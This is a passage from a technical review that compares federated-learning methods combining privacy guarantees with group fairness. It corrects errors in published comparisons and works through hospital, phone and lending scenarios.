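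| SaFer-FL | Both tested | None fixed | Training, and prediction as tested | Secure aggregation | Noise* | Secure aggregation and differential privacy* | Not stated | Key dealer, server and all clients |
| FDP-Fair | Cross-silo | Demographic parity | Training and prediction | Noise on everything sent* | Same noise* | Differential privacy* | One record | Own client |
| Encrypted FairFed | Cross-silo | Equal opportunity or demographic parity | Training | Homomorphic encryption | Encryption error* | Homomorphic encryption and its error* | One record | Server, and enough clients not to collude |
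| CryptoFair-FL | Cross-silo | Demographic parity; equalized odds in name | Training | Encryption | None | Encryption, and differential privacy for counts* | One record | Coordinator and a majority of clients |
| AFed | Cross-silo | Demographic parity | Training | None | None | None | None | Server |

Eight of these methods claim differential privacy for the final model or its thresholds. Only the multiplier method's claim has no caveat, and someone must still build the protocol that adds its noise. The caveats on the other claims vary in seriousness. FDP-Fair needs a somewhat larger privacy budget or more noise, while FPFL and PUFFLE need a different algorithm.

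Two entries differ from what the papers suggest. El Bacha and colleagues include sex among the model's input features in both of their tests of SaFer-FL, so those models cannot make a prediction without it. The method itself uses the sensitive attribute to weight training records, which would not require it at prediction. Ali and colleagues list equalized odds as a criterion for CryptoFair-FL, but their protocol collects only four counts per client, one for each combination of group and prediction. Equalized odds also requires the true outcomes, and therefore eight counts.

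### Errors in published comparisons

Several papers include a table or summary comparing their method with earlier ones, but some of the entries contradict the papers they describe.

| Comparison by | Method described | Entry | What the method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padala and colleagues | Mozannar and colleagues | Protects training data but not the sensitive attribute | Protects only the sensitive attribute |
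| Padala and colleagues | Mozannar and colleagues | Covers equalized odds but not demographic parity | Covers both |
| Bendoukha and colleagues | FPFL | Targets equal opportunity | Targets demographic parity or equalized odds |
| Bendoukha and colleagues | FPFL | Private only if nobody colludes | Each client adds its own noise, which colluding parties cannot remove |
| Bendoukha and colleagues | FedFB | Differential privacy for updates | Rounds the group statistics and adds no noise |
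| Bendoukha and colleagues | Multiplier method | Differential privacy for updates | Secure computation hides the updates, and the noise protects their sum |
| El Bacha and colleagues | PrivFairFL-Pre | Assumes that servers execute the protocol honestly | Has versions for a server that deviates from it |

Padala and colleagues reverse the two kinds of protection in their entry for Mozannar and colleagues, although that paper's title refers to "private demographic data". The mistake may have arisen because the entry shares a row with a 2019 paper by Cummings and colleagues on whether privacy and fairness are compatible.

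Another row in the same table lists three private federated learning methods as protecting training data but not the sensitive attribute. This is misleading, because a differential privacy guarantee that covers a person's whole record covers every field in it, including sex or ethnicity. A guarantee for the sensitive attribute alone, however, leaves the other fields unprotected.

The mistake about the multiplier method could lead an operator who relied on the comparison to send updates without secure computation, even though the updates contain no noise when they leave the device. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues decided against having each device add enough noise to protect its own update, because the resulting models are often poor.

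A comparison also depends on which methods it includes. Bendoukha and colleagues conclude that their method "consistently outperforms closely related work", but their table leaves out PrivFairFL and the original FairFed. PrivFairFL would have been an especially useful comparison because it also combines cryptography, differential privacy and group fairness.

Authors have also repeatedly overlooked earlier work when claiming novelty. In 2021, Padala and colleagues presented FPFL as the first method to bring fairness and privacy guarantees to federated learning. In 2024, Corbucci and colleagues wrote that PUFFLE was the first in the field to address privacy, utility and fairness together. In 2026, Ali and colleagues wrote that existing work treated privacy and fairness in federated learning as separate concerns. That same year, El Bacha and colleagues wrote that they knew of no protocol combining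 secure aggregation, differential privacy and fairness, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues had proposed that combination five years earlier.

Claims about a single method can also change between versions. The abstract of the 2022 PrivFairFL paper claimed "complete and formal privacy guarantees", but the published version, *Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2025), claims only "formal privacy guarantees". The later wording is more accurate because the method's stated privacy budget covers the group counts but not the training.

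### What a tick leaves out

Even a correct tick for "privacy" says little without the adversary, the unit of privacy and the number of rounds.

Bendoukha and colleagues mark every method in their table as assuming an "honest but curious" adversary, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. The label doesn't cover how many parties can collude. In encrypted FairFed, privacy fails once the number of colluding clients reaches the decryption threshold. CryptoFair-FL tolerates a server that colludes with fewer than half of the clients. It also relies on a coordinator that Ali and colleagues call semi-trusted and a single point of failure. In FPFL, the server receives all of the model's parameters because it has to average them, although Padala and colleagues describe it as able only to query the trained model and observe its outputs.

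Confusion about the unit of privacy can change the amount of noise by a factor of thousands. To prevent attribute inference in CryptoFair-FL, Ali and colleagues add Laplace noise to the published fairness gap, with scale

2√T / (ε_inf · n),

where T is the number of rounds, n is the number of participants and ε_inf sets the strength of the protection. They write that an attacker can then guess a participant's sensitive attribute with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε_inf/2. But the participants in their system are institutions, and a hospital does not have a race.

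Suppose 30 hospitals train for 100 rounds with ε_inf = 0.1, which should limit the attacker's success to 55 per cent. If n is the number of hospitals, the noise has a scale of 6.7, which makes the published gap useless because a real gap cannot exceed 1. If n is the number of hospital admissions in the dataset, 523,740, the scale is 0.0004 and the noise hardly matters. The paper defines n as the number of institutions, but the accurate fairness measurements it reports would be impossible with noise at a scale of 6.7.

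The number of rounds matters for cryptographic protection as well as for noise. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences in federated learning, the proofs for secure aggregation apply to each round separately and do not cover attacks that combine information from several rounds. Suppose the server sees only totals, and five hospitals' values for a model parameter add up to 5.2. In the next round one hospital is absent and the total is 4.1. If the other four values have barely changed, the server can infer that the absent hospital's value was about 1.1.

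Papers sometimes describe a fairness method as compatible with privacy techniques without combining the two. *Fairis* (2026) weights clients' updates to limit the influence of clients who try to make the model unfair. Clients send their fairness scores to the server unencrypted. The paper calls differential privacy for the updates "orthogonal" to its method, but noise in the updates would not protect the scores, which clients also calculate from their records.

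*Fairis* also states that the scores reveal how biased the clients are relative to one another, but not the underlying group statistics. For small groups, however, a score can reveal those statistics. Suppose a hospital has 7 qualified women and 11 qualified men, and its score is the exact difference between their true positive rates, −1/77. Anyone who knows the group sizes can work out that the model accepted 5 of the women and 8 of the men, since 5/7 − 8/11 = −1/77 and no other counts give that difference. The paper leaves calculating the weights by secure multiparty computation to future work and names the framework of Bendoukha and colleagues as the closest existing approach.

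### How surveys classify the methods

Salazar and colleagues classify work on group fairness in federated learning along six dimensions:

- how the data are divided among clients
- where the fairness correction takes place
- which technique it uses
- what broader concerns it addresses
- how it handles sensitive attributes, including combinations of them
- which datasets and applications it covers

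This is useful for finding methods that work similarly, but it does not separate them by the strength of their privacy guarantees. FairFed and its encrypted version both correct unfairness by reweighting clients at the server, so they would be close together on the first three dimensions. But the server sees every client's model in FairFed and none of them in the encrypted version.

A table in the survey also compares it with eight earlier surveys across nine columns, and only its own row is fully ticked. The columns match the survey's own topics, so this result was almost inevitable. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, the 2023 survey, has one full tick, for discussing the challenges of group fairness, and two partial ticks. The table has no column for that paper's main subject, the tension between privacy and fairness.

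Salazar and colleagues observe that surveys of privacy in federated learning, in turn, often overlook fairness. Surveys of trustworthy AI cover both, but as separate topics among several others. So a reader who wants to know whether a fairness method protects individual patients or only hides updates from the server has to consult the original papers. Three of the thirteen methods in the main table (SaFer-FL, FDP-Fair and CryptoFair-FL) also date from 2026, after the survey's search ended in March 2025.

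### Five hospitals that hold the attribute

Suppose five hospitals want to train a model that detects a disease equally well in two ethnic groups. Each hospital has thousands of patients from both groups and records their ethnicity. The hospitals want to protect each patient's data from the server, the other hospitals and later users of the model.

Equal opportunity is the natural criterion because it compares, across groups, how often the model detects the disease in patients who have it. As published, FDP-Fair instead targets demographic parity, which would be inappropriate if the disease were more common in one group. Xue and Yu expect that FDP-Fair would need only minor changes to target equal opportunity.

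FDP-Fair has two practical advantages for hospitals. Each hospital sends statistics only twice, so the privacy loss does not accumulate over hundreds of training rounds. Xue and Yu call their setting non-interactive, but the hospitals need the combined results of the first step before they can begin the second. Each hospital can also choose its own privacy budget. The server gives less weight to noisier statistics, so a hospital with a strict budget has less influence on the model and the thresholds. If that hospital treats most of the minority patients, the model could suit them less well. The method also becomes much less accurate as the number of features grows, which rules it out for medical images.

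The multiplier method is labelled cross-device, but it could also suit the hospitals if they treated each patient as a user. In every round, each hospital would calculate and clip a separate vector for each selected patient, sum the clipped vectors, add a share of the noise and send the result through secure aggregation. In the test on Adult with 1,000 users per round, the fairness gap almost disappeared at ε = 2. That test had about 16,000 users in total, as many as five hospitals with 3,200 patients each.

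The hospitals would have to decide how much collusion to guard against. If each adds a fifth of the required noise variance, four colluding hospitals can subtract their own noise, leaving the fifth hospital's patients protected by noise with only 45 per cent of the intended standard deviation. To prevent this, each hospital could add the full amount, but this would make the noise in the total 2.2 times as large.

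Reweighting with noisy counts, followed by DP-SGD at each hospital, is simpler and does not need PrivFairFL's computing servers, but it does not guarantee a particular fairness gap. At ε = 1, the combined noise from five hospitals has a standard deviation of 3.2 in each count, compared with 1.4 if the servers add noise once. Neither amount of noise would matter for a category with hundreds of patients.

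Other methods fit less well:

- FPFL and PUFFLE suit hospitals in principle, but as published they do not provide the privacy they promise.
- Encrypted FairFed hides each hospital's model from the server, but the final model has no valid privacy guarantee.
- SaFer-FL asks each client which group it belongs to, and a hospital has no answer. The same is true of the 20 artificial clients in its COMPAS test, which can hold records of both men and women.

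Secure aggregation on its own would provide little protection with so few clients. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies how much information about one client's data leaks through the combined update. When clients send a single gradient per round, the theoretical upper limit on this leakage is inversely proportional to the number of clients. The limit for a round with 1,000 phones would therefore be 200 times lower than for a round with five hospitals.

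Even a valid privacy guarantee for each patient does not protect a hospital's overall statistics, such as the share of its patients who belong to the minority. Other hospitals could also learn that the hospital's patients have unusually high rates of the disease.

### A million phones with one user each

Suppose a company wants to train a model on a million phones. Each phone stores its owner's sex, and the company should not learn this or anything else about an individual owner. The privacy guarantee must therefore treat all of a user's data as one unit.

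This rules out most of the methods in the table. FPFL measures the gap between groups within each client, which is impossible on a phone with one owner. PUFFLE can supply statistics on the missing group, but each phone would have to add enough noise by itself to hide its records. In AFed, each client trains a classifier to distinguish the groups, but a phone has examples of only one. FDP-Fair would treat every phone as a separate site with its own noise. SaFer-FL requires a secret channel between every two clients, about 500 billion in total. Ali and colleagues consider CryptoFair-FL practical for up to about 100 institutions.

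The multiplier method is designed for this case and can handle several sensitive attributes and most fairness criteria. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues exclude predictive parity, which requires that people who receive the same prediction be equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whatever their group. But the evidence for large populations is limited, and the gap remained above the target in the test on handwritten digits with reduced noise.

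PrivFairFL-Pre would also work if the company limited how many records each user contributes and protected the training separately. Suppose each user contributes 10 records, and the smallest combination of group and outcome has 100,000 of the 10 million records. As in the earlier example with the same limit, the servers would add noise with a standard deviation of 28 at ε = 1, which is 0.03 per cent of the smallest count. If every phone added that much noise itself, the total noise would have a standard deviation of 28,000, or 28 per cent of that count.

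PrivFairFL-Post, as published, would be too slow for 10 million records. With three servers, it took 2.2 hours to process about 26,000 records, so 10 million would take about five weeks if the time grows in proportion. Noisy histograms of the scores would provide the same information much faster.

No method in the table can check whether users have entered their sex correctly. If many users leave it out or enter it wrongly, the company could reduce the measured gap without reducing the real one. With group-specific thresholds, some decisions could also reveal the user's group.

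### Lenders that may not record ethnicity

Suppose several lenders want to train a credit model together and make it fair to ethnic groups, but the law forbids them to ask for or record applicants' ethnicity. None of the thirteen methods works here as published, because all of them need the client, in this case the lender, to supply the attribute for every training record. Encrypting the attribute does not help, since the lender would have to collect it first. FDP-Fair and PrivFairFL-Post also need each new applicant's ethnicity to choose a threshold.

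*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) identifies fairness without sensitive attributes as a key area for research. It suggests redefining fairness as "equal access to effective models", for example by adapting the model to each client. This could help when each client is one person's phone. It would do little for borrowers when each client is a lender, because a model adapted to a lender can still treat applicants from different ethnic groups unequally.

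The lenders could use minimax training without group labels, but they could not use it to check whether the model treats ethnic groups equally. Estimating ethnicity from surnames and addresses would allow a rough audit. An outside auditor should make the estimates, because the lenders are not allowed to record ethnicity themselves.

The most direct solution is an independent organization that is legally allowed to collect ethnicity from volunteers. The lenders could supply predictions and outcomes for the same people, and secure computation could match the two sets of data so that neither side sees the other's. The result would need added noise, because a series of exact answers about different models can reveal individuals' ethnicity. The organization could report only the size of the gap, or return noisy multipliers that the lenders use to correct the model during training.

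If volunteers do not trust the organization with their true ethnicity, they can randomize their answers, but this can hide a violation. In *FedPF* (2025), Sun and colleagues give a condition for when it does. With two groups, a true gap Δ and a permitted gap α, they write that the system cannot reliably detect a violation if

ε < ln(1 / (Δ/α − 1)).

For a true gap of 0.20 and a permitted gap of 0.05, the right-hand side is ln(1/3) = −1.1. Since ε cannot be negative, the formula implies that no amount of noise could hide the violation. This is wrong, because at ε = 0 the answers are coin tosses and contain no information about ethnicity. The formula apparently multiplies the gap by π, the probability of a true answer. For groups of equal size, the correct factor is 2π − 1, which puts the gap between reported groups below 0.05 when ε is less than about 0.51. At ε = 0.5, the true gap of 0.20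 appears as 0.049. An auditor who corrects for the randomization can still find the violation, but needs many more volunteers.

Even this arrangement would leave most applicants out of the audit. The gap would be measured only among the volunteers, and the lenders could not tell from their own records whether other applicants fared worse.
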